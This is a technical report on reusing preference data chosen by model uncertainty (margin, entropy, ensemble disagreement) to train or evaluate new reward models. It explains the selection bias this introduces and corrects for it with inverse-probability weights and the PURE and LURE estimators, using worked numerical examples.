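# Reusing Preference Data Selected by Model Uncertainty for New Models and Evaluations

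## Preference data and selection by uncertainty

Preference data record which of two AI responses a person or an AI judge preferred. Developers use them to train language models to give answers people like, and to measure how closely a model's rankings match human ones. Each record requires someone to read the responses or a call to a large model, so researchers have looked for ways to collect fewer records. In active learning, a common approach, a partly trained model scores a large pool of unlabelled comparisons, and annotators label only those for which its predictions are least certain. The resulting dataset reflects where one model was uncertain at one time, but other people may later want to use it for a different model or for a purpose its collectors did not anticipate.

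### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the response that the annotator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. In the example, a user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source because political positions change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The preference pair records that choice, but not how strong the preference was or whether it was based on the name or the caution.

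To turn many such choices into something a computer can optimise, developers fit a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a numerical score r. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means adjusting the model's parameters to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula, which means maximizing the sum of log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(other)). Engineers usually replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number. Liu and colleagues point out that the labels carry information only about gaps between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no probability, so a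 score of 4.2 means nothing by itself.

In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developers then train the policy (the language model that writes the responses) to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses the same pairs and skips the separate reward model. The derivation is short. For any reward function, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty has a known form: its probability for a response is proportional to the reference policy's probability times exp(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for r gives

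r(response) = β log [policy probability / reference probability] + a term that depends only on the prompt

That last term takes a lot of computation, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula then predicts human preferences using only the policy's own probabilities, and developers can fit it to preference pairs by the same likelihood. The first term is called the implicit reward. It gives every DPO policy a score gap, or margin, for any two responses, so developers can use the policy to choose which pairs to label.

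### One round of active collection

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) describes the procedure as a loop with a starting model, a scoring rule, a budget and a number of rounds. Each round runs as follows.

1. The collectors assemble a pool of unlabelled pairs. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, work from a fixed pool. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, draw new prompts every round and generate two responses to each with the latest version of the policy they are training.
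2. The selector, the model whose uncertainty decides which pairs get labels, scores every pair in the pool. This step needs no labels.
3. The collectors choose pairs by score until they reach the round's budget. As Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, note, they can take the top scorers outright or draw at random with probabilities proportional to the scores. Under the first rule a low-scoring pair has no chance at all of a label in that round.
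4. A person or an AI judge labels the chosen pairs.
5. The collectors retrain the selector on all the labels so far. Muldrew and colleagues restart from the original weights each time, on the assumption that labels cost more than computing.

The loop repeats until the budget is spent. The selector changes between rounds, so each batch in the finished dataset was chosen by a slightly different model. In Muldrew and colleagues' version, the responses also change because the policy being trained writes them.

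Methods differ in what the selector chooses. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generate responses to each prompt with a pool of 30 open-weight models and label one pair for every prompt, so selection determines which two responses are compared but not which prompts are included. Melo and colleagues also select among prompts. They report that a large batch can include many near-copies of one confusing pair, because the same frozen selector scores the whole batch. They therefore add a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen, so whether a pair is labelled depends on the other selections as well as its own score.

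### Small-margin, entropy and disagreement scores

In an invented example, the selector scores response A at 1.4 and response B at 1.0. Small-margin selection ranks pairs by the gap between their scores, smallest first, so this pair's gap of 0.4 puts it near the front of the queue. Entropy selection converts the gap into a probability that an annotator prefers A, here p = 0.60, and computes −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This gives 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. For a single reward model, the two rules order the pool identically because entropy falls steadily as the gap widens. Shen and colleagues describe entropy sampling as taking the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to one half.

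Muldrew and colleagues also use "entropy" for a different quantity, the spread of responses the policy might write to a prompt, which they estimate from the log-probabilities of sampled responses. This entropy is a property of the prompt, and it can be high because the policy has many ways to phrase an answer, even if it would rank any two of them with confidence.

Collectors measure ensemble disagreement by training several reward models, say five, on the same labels with different random starts or subsamples, and looking for pairs on which the predictions diverge. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) calls this the most common uncertainty-based rule. Papers score the disagreement differently. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, take the variance of the members' probabilities. *Benchmarks and Algorithms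 for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses votes, giving a pair the score v(1 − v) if a share v of the members ranks A first. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, propose a third score, BALD, which is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average of their individual entropies.

Two quite different ensembles could stand behind the same 60% for the invented pair:

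| | Members close together | Members far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Five predictions that A wins | 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.35, 0.20 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Variance | 0.0002 | 0.087 |
| Vote score v(1 − v) | 0 | 0.24 |
| BALD | 0.0006 bits | 0.29 bits |

Selecting by the entropy of the average prediction would send the pair to an annotator in both cases, whereas selecting by any of the disagreement scores would send it only in the second.

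### Uncertainty that labels remove and disagreement that stays

When all five members predict about 60%, more labels will probably not change their predictions. The most likely explanation is that annotators split about 60 to 40 on this pair. When the predictions range from 20% to 95%, the existing labels have not settled the question, and new ones should bring the predictions closer together. Uncertainty that more labels can remove is called epistemic, and uncertainty that remains is called aleatoric.

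Houlsby and colleagues built BALD around this distinction. They argue that plain entropy does not separate the two, so selecting by entropy can keep choosing points near the decision boundary or in regions where the labels are mostly noise. This is a serious defect for preference data, where the noise is large. Melo and colleagues put the usual agreement rate between labellers at 60% to 75%. AI judges are also inconsistent. When Muldrew and colleagues asked for two labels on each of 50 pairs, GPT-4 gave the same label both times for more than 90% of the pairs, and GPT-3.5 for only about 60%.

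Some authors match aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to measured quantities too neatly. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which concerns models that grade single steps of reasoning, equates one model's entropy with aleatoric uncertainty and ensemble variance with epistemic uncertainty. Using ensemble variance this way is reasonable, but a single model's entropy doesn't measure only aleatoric uncertainty. An untrained model that outputs 0.5 for everything has maximal entropy whether or not the annotators agree.

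Ensemble disagreement is also a proxy for error. Models trained on the same labels can make the same mistakes, and Formenti and colleagues note that ensemble members may agree on the wrong answer, or disagree while their average is right. They count a pair as a real error only if the human preference is clearly away from 50% and the ensemble average is on the other side of 50%. Checking either condition requires human labels. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) selected queries by ensemble variance, called this "a crude approximation", and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks.

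Where disagreement remains, a 60 to 40 split can mean that every annotator is unsure, or that 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. Liu and colleagues ask whether, in the second case, a reward model should estimate the average preference across everyone, a subgroup's preference, or each user's own. Selection by uncertainty makes this question more pressing because it can fill a dataset with pairs on which people differ.

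### Two opposite practices called margin selection

A description such as "margin-selected" is ambiguous because some collectors choose the pairs with the smallest score gaps and others choose those with the largest. There are arguments for both choices.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) is guided by the intuition that pairs with small score gaps are the most ambiguous and therefore the most informative to label. If the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, the information that one label adds about the weights is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other, multiplied by a term that grows with the square of the difference between the two responses' features. The first factor falls from 0.25 at a gap of zero to about 0.045 at a gap of 3. Shen and colleagues compare a wide gap to a chess match between a world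 champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player. But a label on two nearly identical responses also adds almost no information, because their features barely differ and the second factor is therefore tiny. Shen and colleagues accordingly favour moderate gaps between responses that differ in many respects.

Muldrew and colleagues instead prioritise the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps, hoping to find those that the policy confidently ranks the wrong way round. DPO weights each pair in training by sigmoid(r(rejected) − r(preferred)), where r is the implicit reward, so a pair with a gap of 3 gets a weight of 0.95 if the policy ranks it wrongly and 0.05 if it ranks it correctly. If the policy's probabilities were accurate, the average weight would be 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that its ranking is correct. This is 0.09 at a gap of 3 and 0.5 at a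 gap of zero, so pairs with small gaps would get more weight on average. Pairs with large gaps can get more only while the policy is overconfident. Muldrew and colleagues base their argument on the early stage of fine-tuning, when the policy's rankings are still often wrong. Other large-gap methods, including two from Melikidze and colleagues, are based on the idea that clear contrasts make good training examples.

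The two practices are already confused in the literature. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes Muldrew and colleagues' rule as maximising the gap, and Shen and colleagues list it as "maximum difference". *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), however, cites Muldrew and colleagues for a baseline that selects the pairs with the smallest gaps. Anyone reusing a dataset collected "following Muldrew" would have to check the code to learn whether its pairs have small or large gaps.

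The margin between a pair's scores also depends on which model produced them, so a pair that is easy for one model can be hard for another. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on filtering pairs that already have labels. Some researchers keep pairs with large margins under a reward model, while others keep pairs with small margins under the policy, and one filter can keep a pair that the other discards. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scored one response 6.2 points higher, while the policy's implicit reward put the other 5.5 points ahead. The response favored by the policy was correct. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two kinds of margin across a dataset. It also found that pairs chosen for their wide margins under one strong reward model could be ambiguous under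 another that did about as well on a standard leaderboard.

### Selector, consumer and two kinds of reuse

That dependence matters mainly because models other than the selector often use the data. Lowell and colleagues call the model that guided the labelling the acquisition model, and a model later trained on the labelled data the successor model. This report uses the terms selector and consumer instead. A consumer may be a newer or larger reward model, or a policy trained by DPO on pairs that a reward model selected.

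Preference data is reused because labels are expensive, especially when annotators need specialist knowledge, and they remain useful after the model that selected them is no longer in use. Rafailov and colleagues noted that practitioners would like to reuse public preference datasets rather than gather their own. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, they suggested first training the reference policy on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch between the two models. Such reuse is now routine. For experiments in 2026, Oh and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022, and fine-tuned models as recent as Qwen3 on the dataset's preferred responses.

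Whether actively selected data are reusable is really two questions, with different yardsticks.

Reuse for training succeeds if the new model does at least as well when trained on the selected data as when trained on a random sample of equal size from the same pool. This is the right comparison because the collectors could have labelled a random sample for the same budget. Lowell and colleagues use one model to select a training set and train a second model on it. They then compare the second model's score on held-out test data with its score after training on the same number of randomly chosen examples. They also compare it with the second model's score after training on data it selected for itself. A dataset can fail this harder standard and still have been worth collecting.

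Reusing data for measurement means estimating a quantity defined over a whole population, such as the share of all pairs in the pool on which a reward model ranks the responses as annotators do. Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of clear pairs and 55% of near-ties, and near-ties make up a fifth of the pool. Its accuracy on the pool is 87%, but on a dataset of near-ties alone it would score about 55%. Collecting ten times as many near-ties would make that estimate more precise without reducing its bias. Data are reusable for measurement if this bias is absent or can be removed, which depends on what the collectors recorded about how they chose pairs. The population must also be specified, because the pool may not represent what users ask and the annotators may not represent the users.

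A dataset can be useful for training a new reward model but not for evaluating it, or the reverse. Training on near-ties might improve the model a great deal, but testing on them might badly distort the estimate of its accuracy. A sample with well-documented selection probabilities (the chance each pair in the pool had of being labeled) might give a sound estimate of accuracy but train the model no better than random pairs would.

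## Statistical theory: bias in averages and the weights that correct it

### Two reward models and one selected dataset

Suppose reward model A selects pairs from a pool of 1,000 preference pairs. A has large margins on 800 easy pairs and agrees with people's rankings on 95% of them. It has small margins on the other 200 pairs, which are hard, and agrees with people on only 60% of those. A's accuracy on the whole pool is therefore 88%, since it ranks 760 easy pairs and 120 hard pairs correctly.

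The collectors favor pairs with small margins, labeling each easy pair with probability 0.05 and each hard pair with probability 0.5. On average, they label 40 easy pairs and 100 hard ones. A ranks 38 of the easy pairs and 60 of the hard ones correctly, so its raw average is 98 out of 140, or 70%.

The error differs between models, so the dataset can rank them in the wrong order. An underestimate of 18 points for every model would do little harm, because it would preserve their order. Reward model B is right on 90% of the easy pairs and 75% of the hard ones, so its accuracy on the pool is 87%, just below A's. On the selected pairs it is right 36 + 75 = 111 times out of 140, or 79%.

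| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Whole pool | Raw average of the 140 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A (the selector) | 95% | 60% | 88% | 70% |
| Reward model B | 90% | 75% | 87% | 79% |

B comes out nine points ahead because the collectors sought out the pairs on which A is weak. Hard pairs make up 20% of the pool but 71% of the labels. A much milder selection rule would also have reversed the order. A leads by 5 points on easy pairs and trails by 15 on hard ones, so B overtakes it once hard pairs exceed a quarter of the labels. This happens when a hard pair is over a third more likely than an easy one to be labeled.

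In general, the bias of the raw average is approximately a covariance divided by the average selection probability. The covariance is taken across the pool, between a pair's selection probability and whether the model ranks the pair correctly. The bias is −0.0252 / 0.14, or −18 points, for A and −0.0108 / 0.14, or about −8 points, for B. Because the covariance differs between models, applying the same correction to every model's score can't fix a leaderboard built on such data.

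Selecting large margins usually produces the opposite error. If the collectors had swapped the two probabilities, they would have bought 400 easy labels and 10 hard ones, and A would have scored 94%.

### Inverse-probability weights and what they cost

The collectors know how likely each pair was to be labelled, so they can correct the distortion by weighting each label by one over that probability. A labelled easy pair had a 1 in 20 chance, so it counts as 20 pairs from the pool, while a labelled hard pair counts as 2. The weighted averages are (38 × 20 + 60 × 2) / 1,000 = 88% for A and (36 × 20 + 75 × 2) / 1,000 = 87% for B, which are the correct figures and put A ahead again.

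The weights reduce precision because the estimate now depends heavily on the 40 easy labels, which carry 80% of the total weight. Statisticians often summarise this loss by the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / (40 × 20² + 100 × 2²) = 61, so the 140 labels give roughly the precision of 61 random ones.

The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it is convenient but crude. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstructed its derivation and found that a series of approximations removes the quantity being estimated from the formula. They warn that the same weighted samples can work well for estimating one quantity and very badly for another. The documentation for *balance* (2023), a software package for weighting surveys, states the underlying assumption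 that the weights are unrelated to the outcome.

With uncertainty-based selection, weights and outcomes are related by design. The variance of the weighted average under independent selection gives the size of this effect in the example. For a quantity unrelated to A's margins, such as how often people prefer the first response shown (say 50% in both groups), the 140 labels indeed give as precise an estimate as 61 random ones. For A's accuracy, they are equivalent to about 109 random labels, because A makes few errors on the easy pairs, which have the large weights. For B's accuracy, they are equivalent to about 74. The same budget would have bought 140 random labels, which would have given a more precise estimate in all three cases.

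The weights also do not guarantee the right ranking in any one dataset. If the two models' errors are unrelated within each group, the weighted difference between them has a standard error of 4.7 points, while A's true lead is only 1 point. Weighting would put A first in only about 58% of repeated collections. A random sample of 140 would do so in about 61%, so a gap this small needs more labels. The raw average would wrongly put B first about 99% of the time, and the collectors could not tell from the data that the ranking was wrong.

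If the collectors decide on each pair independently, the number of easy labels varies by about 6 in either direction, and 6 extra labels at a weight of 20 inflate the weighted count of pairs by 120. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 1,000 removes most of this noise, reducing the standard error of A's accuracy from 12 points to 2.9. It also introduces a small bias, which shrinks as labels accumulate.

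### A coin toss for every pair

The example assumed fixed probabilities for two known groups, but in real active learning the probabilities change whenever the selector does. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) showed that the weights still correct the bias when this happens.

In their algorithm, unlabelled examples arrive one at a time. For example number t, the learner uses the example itself and everything it has seen so far to compute a probability p_t. It then tosses a coin that lands heads with that probability. On heads it requests the label and stores the example with weight 1/p_t; on tails it moves on. After each step it refits its model to the weighted examples. The estimated loss of any model h after T examples is

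L_T(h) = (1/T) × the sum over t of (Q_t / p_t) × loss of h on example t

where Q_t is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The loss could be 1 when a reward model ranks a pair wrongly and 0 otherwise, in which case L_T estimates its error rate.

This estimate is unbiased because Q_t has mean p_t whatever happened earlier. Q_t / p_t therefore has mean 1, and each example contributes its true loss on average. The probability p_t may depend on past labels in any way, but not on the label the learner is deciding whether to request.

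This argument does not depend on which model set the probabilities. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) states the property for any function of an example and its label, so it covers the loss of reward model B, even if someone builds B years after the collection ended. This is the main theoretical reason to think that selected data can be reused for measurement.

The argument does not cover a model trained on the same labels. Such a model fits those labels better than new ones, and weighting cannot correct for this, so the model needs to be tested on other pairs.

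Beygelzimer and colleagues also bounded the error. If every p_t is at least some minimum p_min, then with probability 1 − δ no model in a finite set H has an estimated loss further from the truth than

(√2 / p_min) × √((ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / T)

The bound goes to zero as T grows, so the estimates converge. For small samples it is far too loose to use as an error bar. For example, with two models, 1,000 pairs, p_min = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, it is 187 percentage points. But it does show the danger of small probabilities, since halving the smallest one doubles the bound. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) also analyses the coin-toss scheme with a positive minimum probability.

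One version of the algorithm closely resembles ensemble disagreement for reward models. Beygelzimer and colleagues trained ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data and set p_t to 0.1 plus 0.9 times the largest difference in loss between any two trees. When the trees agreed completely, the learner still requested the label with probability 0.1. In distinguishing handwritten 3s from 5s, it requested 65.6% of the labels and matched a learner that saw all of them. The researchers noted that, because they knew the sampling bias, they could use the collected data to check how other versions of the algorithm would have performed. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) examines their further suggestion that the weights would "perhaps" make the samples better training data for other models. Unbiased averages do not imply this benefit.

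### Drawing from a pool without replacement

People who collect preference data usually have a fixed pool of pairs and a fixed budget. They can decide independently at random whether to label each pair, but then they don't control how many labels they buy. More often they draw one pair, label it, remove it from the pool, perhaps update the selector, and draw again. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives the weights for this case.

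Let N be the number of pairs in the pool, M the number of labels, and q_m the probability, at step m, of drawing the pair that the collectors drew. The obvious weight, 1/(N q_m), underestimates the loss even when the draws are uniformly random. With N = 4 and M = 2, a uniform first draw has q = 1/4 and weight 1. The second draw is from the three remaining pairs, so it has q = 1/3 and weight 3/4. The weights average 7/8, so the estimated loss is, on average, an eighth too low. In a large pool, collectors who labelled every pair would get about half the true value.

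This is because the second draw can only represent the pairs still in the pool. Averaged over the possible draws, the weighted loss at step m equals the summed loss of the remaining pairs divided by N, which leaves out the pairs already drawn. Weighting by each pair's overall chance of entering the dataset would avoid the problem. But when the selector learns during collection, that chance depends on labels that would have been seen only if selection had gone differently, so nobody can compute it.

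Farquhar and colleagues add the missing part back, using labels the collectors already have:

a_m = loss at step m / (N q_m) + (sum of the losses at earlier steps) / N

Each a_m is now an unbiased estimate of the average loss, which statisticians call "risk". The plain unbiased risk estimator (PURE) is the mean of a_1 to a_M. When the terms for each pair are collected, PURE multiplies the m-th pair's loss by a weight of 1/(N q_m) + (M − m)/N, then divides the sum of the weighted losses by M.

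PURE has an odd feature. Under uniform drawing with N = 4 and M = 2 its weights are 1.25 and 0.75, so the first label counts for more than the second for no good reason. The levelled estimator, LURE, fixes this by taking a weighted mean of the a_m, with constants c_m = N(N − M) / ((N − m)(N − m + 1)) chosen so that every step's weight averages exactly 1. The result is

LURE = (1/M) × the sum over m of v_m × loss at step m

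v_m = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1)

If the draws are uniform or the collectors label the whole pool, every v_m is 1 and LURE is the ordinary average. Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE's variance is no higher than PURE's under a mild condition on the selection rule, and they recommend LURE in all cases.

Suppose a pool contains four pairs, three easy and one hard, and the collectors label two of them. While the hard pair is in the pool, the selector is three times as likely to draw it as any remaining easy pair. The first draw therefore takes the hard pair with probability 3/6 and a given easy pair with probability 1/6. For N = 4 and M = 2, the formula reduces to v_1 = 1 + (2/3) × (1/(4q_1) − 1) and v_2 = 1/(3q_2).

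If the hard pair comes first, v_1 = 1 + (2/3)(1/2 − 1) = 2/3. Each of the three easy pairs then has probability 1/3, so v_2 = 1. If an easy pair comes first, v_1 = 1 + (2/3)(3/2 − 1) = 4/3. The hard pair then has probability 3/5 and would get v_2 = 5/9, while each remaining easy pair has probability 1/5 and would get v_2 = 5/3.

Now take a reward model that ranks the hard pair wrongly and the three easy ones correctly. Its true error rate is 25%.

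| Order of the two draws | Chance | v_1 and v_2 | Raw error rate | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, then easy | 50% | 0.67 and 1.00 | 50% | 33% |
| Easy, then hard | 30% | 1.33 and 0.56 | 50% | 28% |
| Easy, then easy | 20% | 1.33 and 1.67 | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all draws | | | 40% | 25% |

The raw average is 15 points too high, while LURE gives the correct value of 25% on average. The obvious weights 1/(N q_m) would give 18.75%. But no single row shows 25%, and people reusing a dataset have only one collection, whereas LURE is unbiased as an average over many.

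### Nonzero probabilities and a log of them

These results require that every pair still in the pool has some chance of being drawn next and that the collectors record that chance.

The first condition refers to a pair's actual chance of being selected. Top-k selection, which takes the pairs with the smallest margins in strict order, gives the next pair a probability of 1 and every other pair a probability of 0. LURE's formula still returns weights if one enters q = 1 at every step, but they mean little. For 140 pairs taken in order from a pool of 1,000, the weights would run from 0.14 down to 0.001 and average about 0.07 instead of 1. If those 140 all came from the hard group and A's errors were spread evenly among them, A would appear to be wrong on about 3% of the pool, when it is actually wrong on 12%.

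Some rules are random but leave part of the pool out of reach. Farquhar and colleagues give the bias that remains in this case. If I is the set of pairs that can never be drawn, then on average

LURE = true average loss − (1/N) × (sum of the losses on the pairs in I)

The estimator counts every unreachable pair as a pair with no loss. Suppose the collectors could only ever draw hard pairs. Errors on the easy pairs account for 4 of A's 12 points of error and 8 of B's 13, so LURE would on average give A an error rate of 8% and B one of 5%, and B would again appear better, even after weighting. The collectors could not detect the problem from the labels either. Even if they labelled all 200 hard pairs, A's accuracy could still be anywhere between 12% and 92%, depending on the 800 unlabelled pairs. Narrowing this range requires labelling some of those pairs, for instance in a new random sample.

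The second condition is that the selection was recorded. If pairs were selected by independent coin tosses, the record must contain one probability per labelled pair. If they were drawn sequentially, it must contain the order of the draws, the probability at each step, and the sizes of the pool and the budget. Reconstructing these later would require the selector's model weights at every round, the complete pool including pairs that were never labelled, and the exact selection code. Farquhar and colleagues remark that scores such as BALD, the measure of ensemble disagreement, are often so noisy that a supposedly deterministic rule is random in practice. This does not help a later user, because nobody recorded the resulting probabilities.

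Few people who collect data this way have paid attention to the bias. Farquhar and colleagues looked at the 15 most-cited papers that built on a well-known 2017 method for active learning on images, and found that two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

Some ways of collecting preference data complicate this correction. LURE can accommodate a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen, such as the one Melo and colleagues used, as long as the collectors draw pairs one at a time and log each probability, because q_m may depend on earlier draws. If a selector deterministically chooses which two of 30 responses to compare, 434 of the 435 possible pairs for that prompt have no chance of being selected. When the policy in training writes new responses each round, as in Muldrew and colleagues' version, the weights make the selected data represent that round's pool, but not what a later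 policy would write.

### Making a selection rule correctable

Collectors can satisfy the nonzero condition with a small change to an existing rule. Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways.

The first is a softmax. The collectors draw each remaining pair with probability proportional to exp(T × s), where s is the pair's score, rather than always taking the pair with the highest score. A larger T favours high scores more strongly, and the choice of T matters a great deal. The two invented ensembles from the previous section both had predictions averaging 60%, but their BALD scores were 0.29 and 0.0006 bits. With scores in natural units and T = 10, the pair with widely scattered predictions is about seven times as likely to be drawn as the one with near-agreement. With T = 10,000, the ratio has more than 800 digits, so the second pair has almost no chance of being drawn ahead of the first.

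Farquhar and colleagues used T = 10,000 in their neural network experiments and found that different runs still chose very different pairs because the scores were noisy. In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) used T = 10. They objected that values as high as 10,000 make selection nearly deterministic and interfere with the assumption behind the weights.

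The second way is epsilon-greedy selection. With probability ε the collectors draw uniformly at random from the remaining pairs, and otherwise they take the pair that scores highest under the original rule. Weights can then correct the bias from any rule, but much of the data adds little to the estimate. With ε = 0.1, a pool of 1,000 and 140 labels, about 14 labels come from the uniform draws and get weights between 9 and 10, while the other 126 get weights of 0.14 or less. The weighted estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the randomly drawn labels, and the effective sample size is about 16.

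A better compromise is to draw pairs in proportion to a smooth score and mix in a little uniform sampling. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) do this at every step in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*. They set each remaining pair's probability to (1 − ε) times its share of the total score, plus ε divided by the number of pairs left. No LURE weight can then exceed 1/ε, and pairs with middling scores carry some of the weight.

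### When weighting makes an estimate more precise

Besides removing bias, the weights can make an estimate more precise than one from a random sample of the same size, provided that the selection probabilities are roughly proportional to the losses.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the collectors could draw each pair with probability proportional to the evaluated model's loss on it, LURE would equal the pool's average loss exactly, for any number of labels. High-loss pairs would be drawn more often, but their smaller weights would offset this exactly, so chance would not affect the estimate. In the four-pair pool, this rule would always draw the hard pair first, with q = 1 and v_1 = 1/2. The second pair has no loss, so the estimate would always be (1/2 × 1 + 0) / 2 = 25%.

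The rule is circular, since anyone who knew the losses would not need the labels, so collectors have to estimate the loss. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen et al., 2025) uses the expected loss under a surrogate, a second model that predicts the labels. When the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct label, and the surrogate also stands in for the model under evaluation, this expected loss is the surrogate's entropy. Entropy selection is therefore close to the ideal way to measure the selector itself, provided that the selector's probabilities are accurate and that collectors draw pairs in proportion to entropy instead of taking the top scores. Selecting large margins instead favours the pairs with the lowest expected loss.

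The weights remove the selector's effect on the average of the estimate but not on its spread, so draws that suit one model can be a bad choice for another. In the four-pair pool, LURE's standard deviation for the model that fails on the hard pair is 13 points, compared with 25 for a random sample of two. For a second model that also has an error rate of 25% but fails on one of the easy pairs, LURE is still unbiased, but its standard deviation is 32 points, worse than random sampling.

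Overshooting also reduces precision. In the pool of 1,000, the collectors made hard pairs ten times as likely to be selected as easy ones. When a surrogate can only estimate the loss, selection probabilities should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared loss, as Ashouritaklimi and colleagues note. For A this is √0.05 = 0.22 on easy pairs and √0.4 = 0.63 on hard ones, a ratio of about 3. Selection probabilities of 0.1 for easy pairs and 0.3 for hard ones would also yield 140 labels, and the standard error of A's accuracy would fall from 2.9 points to 2.3, compared with 2.5 for a random sample. B's would fall from 3.8 to 2.7, compared with 2.6 for a random sample. Collectors who expect others to reuse their data therefore have a reason to prefer the gentler rule, which improves precision for A and is nearly as good as random sampling for B.

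### Tests on fixed models

Farquhar and colleagues tested the theory on models with parameters fixed beforehand, so that overfitting could not affect the results. This setup corresponds to evaluating a finished reward model on selected pairs.

In their first test, the researchers fitted a straight line to a toy pool of 101 points. They selected between 10 and 100 of the points using a rule that favoured those far from points already chosen, and repeated the process 1,000 times. The raw average was biased at every sample size smaller than the full pool, while PURE and LURE were unbiased at every size. But distance predicts loss poorly, and in this test the raw average had the lowest variance of the three.

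In the second test they trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, then drew test images by a softmax over BALD scores. They had deliberately made the data noisy and unbalanced, with randomly reassigned labels for 10% of the training images and a hundred times as many zeros as nines. The raw average overestimated the loss because the rule selected the hardest images. PURE and LURE removed the bias, and their variance was similar or lower. On a dataset of clothing images the raw average had little bias, and all three estimates were noisy.

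Murray and colleagues repeated the check with a different kind of network on standard regression datasets, running each experiment 40 times. LURE was again unbiased. The raw average tended to overestimate the loss, and its bias approached zero only as the sample approached the whole pool. The claim about bias already has a proof, and these experiments support it well. However, neither group found a benefit from using the weights while training a neural network.

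The evidence on precision is much more mixed. Berrada and colleagues estimated the loss of Llama 2 models on four text-classification tasks, and LURE's error was typically 32% lower than that of random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a target with 70 billion. The method failed in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter model guided the selection of movie-review sentences for its own evaluation. The researchers traced the failure to wrong labels. Of the 45 sentences on which the model's loss was highest, 75% were mislabeled, and removing the high-loss sentences solved the problem. A confident surrogate gives a mislabeled item a low selection probability, so if the item is sampled, its large loss is multiplied by a large weight. Preference data have many labels that a confident model would not predict, because annotators often disagree.

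Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that random sampling beat LURE on two image-classification datasets, probably because their surrogate tracked the losses poorly. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried LURE with two measures of uncertainty on four benchmarks where language models write out their answers. Neither version did better than random sampling. They attribute this to the individual weights, which become large where the surrogate is confident and the target model is not. Their alternative, which resembles the two-group example at the start of this section, is to sort the pool into five groups by the surrogate's uncertainty, decide how many labels each group gets, and sample at random within each group. Every item in a group then has the same weight, so one misjudged item cannot dominate the estimate. With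 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% relative to random sampling.

Easily obtained predictions for the whole pool can also recover some precision. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use a second model to predict every label, compute the loss that each prediction implies, and apply LURE to the part of the true loss that these predictions don't account for. The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the strength of the adjustment is fixed in advance. With the best adjustment and the same draws, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction term, so a correlation of 0.7 cuts it by about half. For preference data, an AI judge could supply the predictions.

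A weighted estimate also needs an error bar, but the usual formula for independent observations does not apply because each draw depends on the earlier ones. Berrada and colleagues computed error bars by resampling the weighted losses, which worked fairly well in their experiments but has no guarantee. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues have since derived confidence intervals for LURE that are valid in large samples. These intervals require every remaining item's selection probability to be above a fixed fraction of 1/N at every step, a condition that a top-k rule violates from the first draw.

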